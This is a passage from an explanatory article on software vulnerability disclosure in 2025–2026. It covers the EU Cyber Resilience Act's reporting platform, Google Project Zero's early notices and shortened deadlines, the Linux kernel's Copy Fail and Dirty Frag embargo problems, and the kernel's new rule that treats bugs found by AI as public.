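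- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or protective advice within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to create an exploit.
- The other teams can protect their countries with only part of the report.
- The flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure in which the first team is the intermediary.

The team can also withhold a report from a particular country's team if it doubts that team's ability to keep it secret, and it can stop using the platform if someone has broken into it.

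Keeping details from ENISA is harder. In the 72-hour report, the manufacturer must state that no other EU country has seen attacks, that sharing would harm the first country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then sees only an outline until the first team decides the reason no longer applies.

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a basic first version. Companies can't yet submit reports automatically from their own systems and must fill in a web form in English. A company that chooses the wrong national team may have to file again. ENISA appears not to have published how many reports it has received, and its first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. It is therefore too early to say whether the reports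 have helped defenders or leaked.

The Commission's rules on delay, published in April 2026, add detail to the original act. A proposal called the Digital Omnibus would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through one entry point, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* says ENISA would build this entry point on the CRA platform. A single entry point would reduce companies' paperwork, but an intruder could find more sensitive reports in one place.

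### Is a government store of flaws worth the risk?

The main objections date from October 2023, when the CRA was still a draft. Security experts signed an open letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), asking EU officials to reconsider the reporting duty. The digital rights group EFF counted 56 signatories, from organizations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro. Computer Weekly quotes their warning that "dozens of government agencies" would have a real-time database of software with unpatched flaws.

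They expected such a database to attract attackers (WinBuzzer, 2023). They also feared that governments would use it for spying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*.

The EU kept the 24-hour deadline. According to the final act, the duty exists because national teams need to know which flaws attackers are using so that they can help protect important organizations. The Commission adds that the teams can use the reports to put protective measures in place. To limit the risk, the act requires strict security for the platform. If a flaw has no fix, the authorities may share information about it only with those who need it. ENISA must tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident on the platform.

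These safeguards partly address the worry about theft. Someone who broke into the platform would find fewer technical details than the word "database" suggests, but would still learn which products have flaws that work in real attacks. That information is more useful now than in 2023, because AI models can sometimes find a flaw from a rough description. The Commission acknowledges that some national teams may be short of resources or rely on "outdated or vulnerable software."

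The worry about spying has been addressed less well. The CRA's articles on reporting require confidentiality but don't explicitly forbid governments to use the reports for intelligence. The exception for a country's "essential interests" could leave one government as the only authority with the details. An explicit ban might not help much, though, since China's rules include one and it has not reassured foreign critics.

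Reporting is easiest to justify once attacks have begun, because secrecy no longer protects the people under attack. If the CRA had applied during the 2021 Exchange attacks, Microsoft would have had to warn the authorities within a day of learning about them, probably weeks before it had patches. National teams could have helped organizations look for intruders and restrict access to their mail servers. But other criminals could have learned about the flaws from a leak while only a few attackers were using them.

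This argument doesn't apply to a flaw that no attacker is known to have found. Reporting such a flaw early gives the authorities no attacks to investigate, and each additional recipient could be the first to reveal it to an attacker. The EU doesn't require companies to report these flaws, so its rules avoid much of the risk that China's create.

### What a lab's private notice triggers

| What the lab reports | Vendor covered by China's rules | Vendor covered by the CRA |
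|---|---|---|
| A flaw with no known attacks | Must report within two days | Has no duty to report |
| A flaw that attackers are using | Must report within two days | Must send a warning within 24 hours, then the later reports |

The CRA excludes flaws found through good-faith testing, so a lab's proof of concept doesn't make a newly found flaw count as exploited. But if the lab also sends the vendor reliable evidence of attacks, the vendor's 24-hour reporting period begins. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer complaint or a news story can also start this period, even for a product the manufacturer no longer supports.

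The CRA doesn't require a lab to report flaws it finds in other companies' products. The lab may report them voluntarily without taking on new duties, but the authorities share voluntary reports under the same rules as mandatory ones. A lab that wants to limit how many people know about a flaw therefore has a reason to contact only the vendor.

Under the CRA, an unpaid volunteer whose open-source library makes no money has no reporting duty. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects will have a limited duty to report exploited flaws from December 2027. The act's main product rules also take effect then, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). From that date, manufacturers that find a flaw in a component will have to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Maintainers need this information to repair shared code, but sharing it means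 that a lab's notice to one manufacturer can soon reach people the lab has never contacted.

The Chinese duty can also apply when a company learns of a flaw secondhand. Suppose a lab tells a volunteer in Germany about a flaw in the image library, and the volunteer warns a Chinese phone maker that uses the library. The phone maker then has two days to tell the ministry, because the flaw affects its own product. If the rules had existed in 2017, the same would probably have happened with Meltdown and Spectre. If Lenovo heard when Intel told other computer makers, 35 days before publication, the ministry would have had about 33 days' notice.

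A nondisclosure agreement is unlikely to override the duty to report. The lab and the maintainer could instead warn companies subject to the Chinese rules less than two days before the patch's release, so that the companies don't have to tell the ministry about the flaw before it is public. This works for companies that only have to install a finished fix, although their customers get less time to prepare. A company that has to adapt the fix to its own phones and test it needs more than two days. The lab then has to either warn the company earlier, in which case the Chinese government will probably learn of the flaw early too, or leave the company's customers exposed when the patch comes out.

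## Google's practice of announcing that a flaw exists before it is fixed

Private warnings help only the companies that receive them, and any recipient may leak them or have to pass them to a government. Google instead warns everyone at once but reveals very little. On July 29, 2025, its Project Zero team, which had reported Meltdown and Spectre, began a trial called Reporting Transparency. About a week after privately reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the vendor's 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. In iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, a Google spokesperson explained that the week is approximate because of time zones and internal reviews.

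The trial also covers Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind to find flaws. In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found and reproduced without human help. It withheld the details because the maintainers hadn't fixed the flaws yet (iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*).

The notices did not affect the timing of Project Zero's full reports, which had followed a schedule called 90+30 since 2021. A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the fix. Otherwise, Project Zero published on day 90, although it could allow up to 14 more days when a fix was nearly ready.

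### The upstream patch gap

Tim Willis, who led Project Zero, wrote that the trial's main purpose was to shorten the "upstream patch gap," the time between a supplier making a fix available and the makers of finished products including it in their own updates. This gap comes before any delay in users installing those updates. Willis hoped that an early notice would prompt those makers to contact the supplier and prepare.

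One of the first six flaws on the list shows how long this gap can be. The flaw was in the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most Android phone makers build into their phones to play audio, and an attacker could exploit it without the phone's owner doing anything. Project Zero (2026) reported it to Dolby on June 26, 2025. A first fix reached Google's ChromeOS on September 18, but Google's Pixel phone team said it received no patch from Dolby until October 8. Project Zero published the details a week later. On November 12, 139 days after the report, Samsung became the first phone maker to fix its phones. Pixel owners got the fix 54 days after that, when the details had been public for 82 days.

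The notice had been public since July 29, so phone makers had more than two months to prepare before Pixel received the patch, but it doesn't seem to have created much urgency. Project Zero thinks one likely cause of the delay was Dolby's own advisory, which understated the danger. Android rated the flaw "Moderate," while Samsung rated it "Critical." The notice couldn't correct Dolby's understatement because it didn't include the flaw's severity.

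### One entry on the list

In spring 2026, Project Zero's tracking page listed a flaw in libheif, an open-source library that reads a common format for phone photographs. Project Zero reported the flaw on April 28, so the notice was due in early May and the deadline was July 27. The maintainers fixed it on May 18, 20 days after the report.

After seeing the notice, an engineer at a company that makes photo-editing software could find out which products contained libheif, ask the library's maintainers when to expect a fix and set aside time for testing. If the company's website accepted photographs from strangers, it could stop accepting that format for a few weeks. But the engineer couldn't tell which versions were affected or how serious the flaw was, and couldn't write a rule to detect attacks. Once the maintainers had a fix, the tracking page showed the date. The date was probably more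 useful than the original notice, because the upstream patch gap starts on that day.

An attacker would have learned from the notice that libheif contained a real flaw and that its maintainers might need until late July to fix it. The flaw was probably serious, since Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity. The attacker could also have watched the library's public code for the fix. Under 90+30, the full report would not come out until about June 17, a month after the fix. Yet Project Zero says in its FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025) that a public source code patch is usually equivalent to public disclosure. Attackers who already followed libheif closely would have found the patch anyway, but the notice could have drawn in others.

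### An alert or a blueprint?

Willis promised that Google would release nothing before the deadline that it believed would "materially assist discovery," and called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." Project Zero argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker gains nothing useful from hearing that someone has reported one in, say, Android's media server.

This is convincing for very large products. Attackers already assume that Windows has undiscovered flaws, so a notice that names only Windows adds almost nothing. But a small library may or may not have a serious flaw, and attackers learn from a notice that it does. The product names on the list also vary in precision. Microsoft's products are listed as "Windows," while many of Apple's are listed as "Image Codecs," which narrows the search from a whole operating system to the code that decodes pictures.

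An open-source maintainer raised the concern, in a Hacker News discussion titled *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, that announcing a flaw early could help attackers find the repair in a small project. The maintainer's project had seen at most 16 changes in three months, so a dedicated team that knew a flaw existed could check them all. At the pace Barth and colleagues measured for Firefox, an attacker would have had about 3,500 changes to check over the same period. The maintainer could develop fixes in private, but would then have to get a release through several layers of downstream vendors within a day or two.

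Google's practice also conflicts with CERT/CC's advice against teasing flaws and with CNCF's template policy, which bans hints. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, but withholds the names of the affected projects.

### What a product name is worth when AI can search

Willis made the claim in July 2025. Since then, AI models have become much better at searching a named product for flaws. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier quotes the security company Aisle, whose AI system found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, although experts had studied the code for decades. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that an AI system built by Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation. Criminals have also begun to use AI to find flaws. According to The Next Web, Google is highly confident that criminals planning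 widespread attacks used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool.

Simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't automatically make a name more valuable. As an illustration, suppose that one small library in five has a serious flaw that an attacker's AI model can find, and that searching a library costs $500. Without a notice, the attacker has to search five libraries on average, at a cost of $2,500, to find one flaw. With a notice, one search is enough, if the model can find what Google found. In general, for a search cost *c* and a share *p* of libraries with such a flaw,

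saving from a notice = *c* × (1/*p* − 1).

In this example, the notice saves the attacker $2,000. If a search cost only $5, the notice would save $20, and the attacker could search a hundred libraries for what one search costs today. If a search took an expert months and cost $50,000, the notice would save $200,000, but few attackers could afford even the one search they would still need.

Easier search therefore means that a notice saves each attacker less work, but many more attackers can act on it. Naming a product is probably most dangerous when an attacker can search one product thoroughly but not every product. For small libraries, this is more true in 2026 than it was in 2025, so Google's claim is weaker now than when Willis made it. If attackers become able to search every product thoroughly, naming one will matter less again.

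Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks this point is close. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that embargoes matter much less now because attackers can ask their own model to find the flaw. He adds that the hard part is now telling real flaws from false alarms. But if that is the hard part, a notice still helps an attacker, because it shows that at least one real flaw exists.

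### Complaints, and a private list instead

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked that the trial put more pressure on vendors to patch quickly, but thought notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Google lists flaws in its own products. Three of the first six flaws listed were in BigWave, a component of its Pixel phones, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting*. On November 3, 2026, five of the six overdue reports on the tracking page were for Google products, and three of those were more than seven months old. But 33 of the 44 reports still within their deadlines were for Apple products. A casual reader of the list would see Apple's name far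 more often than Google's, though this doesn't show bias in what Project Zero chooses to study.

The volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a video library used in Chrome, Firefox and YouTube, complained after Big Sleep found a flaw in their code for decoding the video in a 1995 computer game. They fixed the flaw, but called the finding "CVE slop" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalog of flaws) and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search hobbyists' code with AI and expect volunteers to fix it. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* links their frustration to the public notice and the 90-day deadline. A notice adds public pressure on volunteers as well as on companies with security departments.

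Willis accepted that notices bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn, but said that such vendors made up only a minority of Project Zero's reports. Notices about these vendors may still help their customers. One participant in the Hacker News discussion said they could put a firewall in front of an affected product exposed to the internet, and customers could ask the vendor about the patch.

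Google could instead warn trusted downstream firms through a private mailing list, and its warnings could include the flaw's severity and temporary protections. Many downstream developers want something like this. In May 2026, one wrote to an open-source security mailing list that they had no time to read every change in every project and "definitely miss things here and there without a heads up." In reply, Obenour (2026) wished that Linux would adopt the security policy of the Xen Project, whose software runs virtual machines. Xen warns a list of approved companies before it publishes a flaw, but Obenour thought doing this for Linux would probably take many more people.

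Project Zero normally refuses to share reports this way. It says private sharing has led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A public notice avoids all three problems, and a small cloud company sees it at the same time as Amazon. But the small company still has to wait for the fix or the full report to learn what it needs to defend itself.

### No sign yet of faster fixes

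Willis said Google would monitor the trial and share its findings, but Google has published no evaluation. Nobody appears to have measured whether the notices speed up repairs or lead to attacks.

The tracking pages allow a rough check. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed about 85% of Project Zero's flaws within 90 days. That share fell to about two-thirds for reports from the second half of 2025, the trial's first year, and was 80% for 2026 reports whose 90 days had ended by November 3. If unfixed reports count as slower than all the others, the median time to a fix fell only slightly, from 76.5 days for the 2025 reports to 70.5 for the 2026 reports.

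The numbers don't show the improvement Google hoped for, but they don't show that the notices slowed fixes either. Project Zero has moved toward flaws in chips and drivers, which are harder to fix, and there is no comparison group of flaws that it reported without a notice.

They also measure mainly how fast suppliers write fixes, whereas the trial was meant to shorten the delay after that. The tracking page has a column for the first date a user's device was known to be protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports closed in 2026. For the other 11, it is the day of the fix, because vendors such as Microsoft and Oracle ship updates straight to their users. Project Zero's page for 2025 reports shows one delay, of 21 days for a Samsung phone. The data therefore omit the upstream patch gap in nearly all the cases where it matters.

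### Fixed publication dates

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero kept the notices but ended the 90+30 schedule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish details a fixed number of days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period is now 90 days and will be 60 days from February 2, 2027, and 30 days from January 3, 2028.

| Vendor releases a fix on | Details public under 90+30 | Now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
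|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Silvanovich gave AI as the reason. With it, attackers find flaws faster and are more likely to rediscover one during an embargo. They can also learn so much from a patch that assuming they exploit the flaw immediately is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior." The extra 30 days therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

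Vendors warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws. They also feared that it would lead vendors to prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones, and that some would stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages. It will still consider exceptions for hardware flaws like Meltdown and Spectre. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

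The change makes the notices more useful to downstream companies. Under 90+30, the publication date depended on when the supplier finished its fix, which outsiders couldn't predict. Now an engineer who sees a notice normally knows the day by which their own product needs protection. But if the deadline is 30 days, a notice that appears after a week leaves only about 23 days to prepare.

Vendors are far from ready for that. Of the 57 reports they closed in 2026, 38 took more than 30 days, and 21 of those took more than 60. At the speed vendors worked in 2025, a 30-day deadline would have made the Dolby flaw public 109 days before the first phone maker fixed it. Silvanovich hopes the schedule will push vendors to work faster, and urges them to plan for protection other than patches, such as temporarily turning off the affected feature.

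## Dirty Frag: a Linux fix that revealed the flaw before the embargo ended

Project Zero now assumes that attackers start using a flaw as soon as its fix is public. In the Linux kernel, a fix usually becomes public before distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu learn of the flaw. This happened with two flaws in spring 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Both times, a working exploit was public while many distributions were still preparing updates.

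### How a kernel fix reaches users

Someone who finds a flaw in the kernel first reports it privately to the kernel's security team and the developers who maintain the affected code. The team checks the report, brings in the right developer and gets a fix into Linus Torvalds's copy of the code as soon as possible, according to a May 2026 message from Kroah-Hartman to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," he wrote, and the team doesn't announce anything to anyone.

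A Linux fix normally goes through public review. Developers discuss patches for networking code, for example, on an open mailing list called netdev. In *Dirty Frag*, an analysis for the security company Reconix, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat point out that reviewers can confirm a fix only if its description explains the mistake, which also explains it to everyone else who reads the list. They treat public review as unavoidable, but kernel developers can choose to avoid it, as they already do when they handle secret hardware flaws in private.

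Distributions get involved last, through linux-distros, a private mailing list that their security teams share and the Openwall project hosts. Openwall's founder, who goes by Solar Designer (2026), quoted the list's rule that anyone who finds a kernel flaw must notify the kernel team and wait for the fix before notifying linux-distros. List members normally avoid keeping a flaw secret once its fix is public, but they make an exception for the kernel. They never keep any flaw secret for more than 14 days. Each distribution then adapts the fix to the older kernel versions it supports, tests the result and sends it to users.

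Finders decide whether to send that notice, and the kernel's documentation discourages it with a warning, in capital letters, not to contact linux-distros until they fully understand what the list will require of them. When Emily Shepherd, a participant on oss-security, called the warning ominous and off-putting, Kroah-Hartman replied, "Great, that's the intention!" He thinks the list "only causes more problems than it is worth."

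### Copy Fail: four weeks without a warning

The security company Theori found Copy Fail with its AI tool, Xint Code, after scanning the kernel's encryption code for about an hour, according to a BleepingComputer report quoted in Tux Machines' *Lots of Coverage About 9 Year Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. This matters most to universities, web hosts and cloud companies that let many people share a computer.

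A security notice from UCLA (2026) gives the main dates. Theori reported the flaw on March 23, and the fix entered Torvalds's code on April 1. The flaw received a CVE number, its entry in the public catalog, on April 22. Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on April 29, when the fix had been public for 28 days. jer (2026) pointed out on oss-security that a message on a public kernel mailing list had hinted at the nature of the flaw even earlier, on March 26.

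Theori had given the kernel team a fully working exploit, but nobody had warned the distributions. "We discovered the thing like everyone else," corsac, a member of Debian's security team, wrote on Mastodon, adding that a warning would have let the team help adapt the fix to Debian's older kernel. Sam James (2026), a Gentoo developer, quoted Theori's Brian Pak as saying the company had since learned that such details "don't automatically get forwarded downstream." Theori had assumed that distributions had their own ways of learning about serious kernel flaws, according to a statement quoted in a Mastodon discussion between cirio and wdormann.

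Kroah-Hartman first suggested that the severity score in the CVE entry should have alerted distributions. Solar Designer found that the kernel's CVE team had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday, four days before publication. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, while the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. The description didn't help either, because the CVE team copies it from the developer's note on the change, which in this case was about removing needless complexity. Kroah-Hartman apologized for being "snarky" but maintained that the scores should be the signal.

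He also argued that the kernel team constantly gets reports of flaws like this one, and that Copy Fail stood out only because Theori published an exploit (Kroah-Hartman). Pak's statement that the security team had received the exploit weeks earlier weakens that defense. Kroah-Hartman couldn't remember whether it had, after hundreds or thousands of later reports. He said the CVE team, a separate group of volunteers, doesn't coordinate with the security team, so the people who scored the flaw may never have seen the exploit, which was the best evidence of how dangerous it was.

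On publication day, Jan Schaumann told the oss-security list that kernels 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 had the fix. James replied that the affected series before 6.18 still had none. According to Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, the distributions using those older series a week later included Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and AlmaLinux 10, on 6.12, and Ubuntu 24.04, on 6.17, while Fedora 44 was already on 6.19.14. Distributions that stay close to the newest kernel could get the fix without knowing why they needed it. Bonifield (2026), in *Severe Linux Copy Fail security flaw uncovered using AI scanning help*, reported that Arch Linux and Fedora already had patches or other protections.

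The rest had to adapt the fix while attackers had a working exploit. Theori's case also reached coordinators late. CERT/CC lists May 6 as the day it notified SUSE, a week after publication and after SUSE had shipped its updates. On May 1, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had already added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws under attack.

### Dirty Frag, day by day

Copy Fail inspired Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kim found two in the kernel's networking code and named the pair Dirty Frag. One was in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other was in the code for RxRPC, which is used mainly by one kind of shared file system. Like Copy Fail, they let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

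Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstructed most of these dates from Kim's write-up and the public mailing lists.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 29 | Kim privately reports the RxRPC flaw, with an exploit, to the kernel security team and posts a patch on the public netdev list |
| April 30 | Kim does the same for the IPsec flaw; nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports it too |
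| May 4 | Chen posts a different IPsec patch on netdev, using the approach that the developers eventually adopt |
| May 7 | The IPsec fix enters the networking developers' public code |
| May 7 | Kim notifies linux-distros and agrees with its members on an embargo until May 12 |
| May 7 | A third party publishes an exploit for the IPsec flaw |
| May 7 | Kim publishes the full write-up and an exploit that uses both flaws |
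| May 8 | The IPsec fix enters Torvalds's code |

Kim dates the final IPsec fix to May 5, but according to the timeline it entered the networking code on May 7. Either way, patches for both flaws had been on a public list for at least a week when the distributions heard about them. Kim had followed the rules, which require anyone who finds a flaw to wait for the fix before contacting linux-distros.

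The third party was a developer known as SiCk. That evening, SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to oss-security, that the exploit came from the public fix. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, had said publicly that the change looked like it belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, recognized what it repaired and wrote an exploit. SiCk had "no contact with anyone on the linux-distros embargo," hadn't seen Kim's work and didn't know about the May 12 date. SiCk ended the message with an apology to Kim.

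Spengler's remark is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it pointed to one of the many patches on netdev. SiCk told iTnews that no AI was involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*), so this was ordinary patch diffing of the kind the 2008 and 2026 studies automated.

### Did anyone break the embargo?

News reports and security advisories said at first that someone had broken the embargo. For example, *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (Tok, 2026) repeated Kim's description of an embargo "broken by an unrelated third party." SiCk disputed the word "broken," telling iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into."

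SiCk's account is self-interested but fits the other evidence. The fix was public, and SiCk's exploit used only the IPsec flaw, while someone who had seen Kim's notice to the distributions would have known about both flaws. SiCk spoke only for "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so somebody else could have leaked Kim's notice, but iTnews identified SiCk as the third party whose publication ended the embargo.

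Expelling a member of linux-distros or shortening the list would have made sense if a member had leaked the flaw, but neither would have stopped SiCk. James thanked SiCk for clearing up the confusion and thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

Laovakul and Pawanawiwat go further and argue that the embargo never protected the secret, because anyone who read netdev could work it out. They say it only kept Kim's exploit code away from attackers until distributions could ship an update. That seems right for the IPsec flaw. But the RxRPC patch had been public a day longer, and no outsider seems to have published an exploit for that flaw before Kim did. Most readers of a public list miss most of what is on it, so an embargo can still help after the patch is public, until someone draws attention to the patch.

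Kim and the distributions had agreed that if a third party published the exploit during the five days, Kim would publish Dirty Frag's exploit as well. The agreement appears in a line from Kim's timeline, quoted in f33dm3bits' *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, a discussion on the Linux.org forum. When a third party did publish, Kim consulted the distributions' maintainers, who asked Kim to go ahead, and everything came out the same day. System administrators got a complete account and could work around both flaws by switching off the affected components, and the distributions could discuss their fixes openly.

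The agreement also had a drawback. SiCk had revealed one flaw, for which developers had a fix. Kim's release gave attackers a working exploit that also used the second flaw, which had no fix in any released kernel. CERT/CC advises publishing whatever guidance exists when an embargo fails, but that guidance doesn't have to include an exploit. Members of linux-distros already had Kim's exploit for testing. People outside the list could use the published one to check whether their machines were safe, but a description and the workaround would have been enough to protect most of them for the few days until updates arrived.

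### Updates, attacks and a flawed fix

On the morning of May 8, Kroah-Hartman announced that the latest stable kernels fixed the IPsec flaw but that no released version fixed the other. AlmaLinux already had an update, and Red Hat, SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were preparing theirs. The Record's *Dirty Frag* says Ubuntu also had one by that day, although Laovakul and Pawanawiwat list it among the distributions still preparing one. By about May 9, users on the Linux.org forum were showing Debian and Fedora kernels with fixes for both flaws, and Rocky Linux had also released a new kernel.

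Several large distributions therefore had updates out before May 12, when the embargo was supposed to end. If the embargo had held, their users could probably have had the fixes before the exploit. Instead, they had about two days with a public exploit and no update, plus the time it took to install the update and restart. The workaround was available at once, but it cut off IPsec connections, which some companies use to link their offices. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat also came across administrators who believed their earlier workaround for Copy Fail protected them from Dirty Frag. It didn't, because the flaws are in different components.

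The evidence that attackers used Dirty Frag is weaker than the evidence for Copy Fail. On May 8 Microsoft reported "limited in-the-wild activity" that might indicate the use of either flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). An exploit for Copy Fail had been public for nine days by then, so the activity may not have involved Dirty Frag.

On May 13 a group called V12 Security published another flaw, Fragnesia, with an exploit. In an analysis that Solar Designer forwarded to oss-security, Kim explained that the IPsec fix had accidentally opened the way to Fragnesia about nine days earlier. People who had installed the update promptly were therefore exposed to it. The first patch proposed for Fragnesia missed some variants, so Kim advised everyone to keep the Dirty Frag workaround in place. The developers had written the IPsec fix before SiCk published anything, so the early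 end of the embargo can't have caused the mistake. But public review of that version, which lasted about three days at most, didn't catch the mistake either.

### Saying less about each fix

The simplest of several proposals on oss-security for protecting users better was to make the notes on security fixes less informative. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, wrote in April that he already leaves out unneeded details, then merges the fix and issues a release. In an exchange quoted by Obenour, Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who have to pass them on.

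Copy Fail and Dirty Frag are an unfair test of this idea. The note on the Copy Fail fix was bland, and no outsider appears to have published an exploit in the 28 days before Theori did, but the distributions overlooked the fix too. The public messages about Dirty Frag named the affected functions and described the mistake, and an exploit appeared within about a week. But when the Dirty Frag patches appeared, Theori had just shown everyone what this kind of flaw looks like, so Spengler and SiCk might well have recognized it from the code alone.

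### Telling distributions sooner

Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros directly about the few flaws likely to attract wide attention, ideally a week before full publication. Kroah-Hartman refused. The team is "NOT allowed to notify anyone about anything 'ahead of time'," he wrote, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. He said this was the only policy under which "all the legal/governmental agencies" had agreed to let the team operate.

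He didn't name the agencies or explain what they had agreed to, so outsiders can't judge how much discretion the team has. But the refusal is consistent with the kernel's procedure for hardware flaws, under which those who only install the fix also get no early notice. The worry behind the refusal is also reasonable, because a team that warned only Red Hat and Debian would have to justify leaving others out, just as a vendor would if it warned only some governments.

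A week's notice would have helped the distributions a lot with Copy Fail, where they had none, but much less with Dirty Frag. A week before May 12 was May 5, only two days before SiCk's exploit, and by then the patches had been public for days. To learn of the flaw before the patches were public, the distributions would have had to hear from Kim or the kernel team in April.

Shepherd wanted the kernel's security team to take over the coordination. It alone would receive reports and decide who needed to know, so the finder would no longer have to contact maintainers, distributions and the CVE team separately. Kroah-Hartman replied that the team's volunteers only fix flaws and don't coordinate. He said that keeping the maintainers out would force "a tiny group of people" to do all the work and would slow down fixes. He also asked whether the current process was leaking, but Shepherd's complaint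 was that the information never reached the people downstream who needed it.

Kroah-Hartman's answer to the distributions is that everyone should run the latest kernel release, which contains all the known fixes. This was good advice for Copy Fail, as Fedora's users found. But many companies pay for a distribution because it keeps an older kernel stable for years, and on April 29 the older series had no fix. Obenour added that even the latest release now comes too late, so anyone who wants to keep up has to look through individual changes.

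Only the proposal to adopt the Xen Project's policy would clearly give distributions notice before a fix became public. Under such a policy, Kim's patches would have stayed private at the end of April while approved companies prepared updates. The policy would require extra people, as Obenour expected, and would keep each flaw secret for longer, though others who find the flaw may not wait. Chen reported the IPsec flaw nine hours after Kim did, and Kroah-Hartman has said that different groups often report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

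Another drawback of private review is that fewer people would check each fix. If reviewers on a public list missed the mistake that led to Fragnesia, a smaller group might miss more. But that group would include the distributions' own specialists. The security company Qualys found them useful in an earlier kernel case, when they "thoroughly reviewed and tested the patches" and had their updates ready beforehand. Even so, Qualys announced in March 2026 that it would stop notifying linux-distros about kernel flaws because the list's rules and the kernel team's had become too hard to reconcile. Solar Designer, who quoted the announcement, said he couldn't blame other researchers for doing the same.

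In late April, Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop embargoing such flaws. The kernel developers soon adopted a similar rule. Greg Dahlman, another developer, replied that AI has made flaws much easier to find without speeding up repairs to match, and that dropping embargoes won't change that.

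## The Linux kernel's decision to treat AI-found bugs as public

In May 2026, the kernel developers adopted the rule that had tempted Jeremy Stanley, telling anyone who finds a kernel bug with the help of AI to treat it as already public. The rule is the strongest challenge so far to warning defenders privately. If anyone with the same model can find the same flaw, secrecy may slow down defenders more than attackers, because only defenders have to respect the embargo.

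### Five to ten reports a day

The rule grew out of an overload of reports on the kernel security team's private mailing list. Willy Tarreau described the load in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* dates the comment to March. About two years earlier, the team received two or three reports a week. That grew to about ten a week over the past year, and the whole increase was "AI slop," or worthless machine-written reports. Since the start of 2026, the team had received five to ten a day, roughly 12 to 35 times the original rate. Most of these reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

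Tarreau also noted that every day, different people were reporting the same bug, which he called "something that never happened before." The private list made this worse because people reporting bugs couldn't see what others had already sent. On May 17, Torvalds wrote that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or answering "that was already fixed a week/month ago," according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

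### From Torvalds's proposal to the written rule

On May 3, Tarreau proposed a guide to which kernel bugs count as security bugs, because most of the bugs reported to the team were ordinary ones. Torvalds wanted to go further, and on May 6 he proposed a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public." He argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" isn't secret. He excluded cases involving "magical special hardware and nation-state level efforts."

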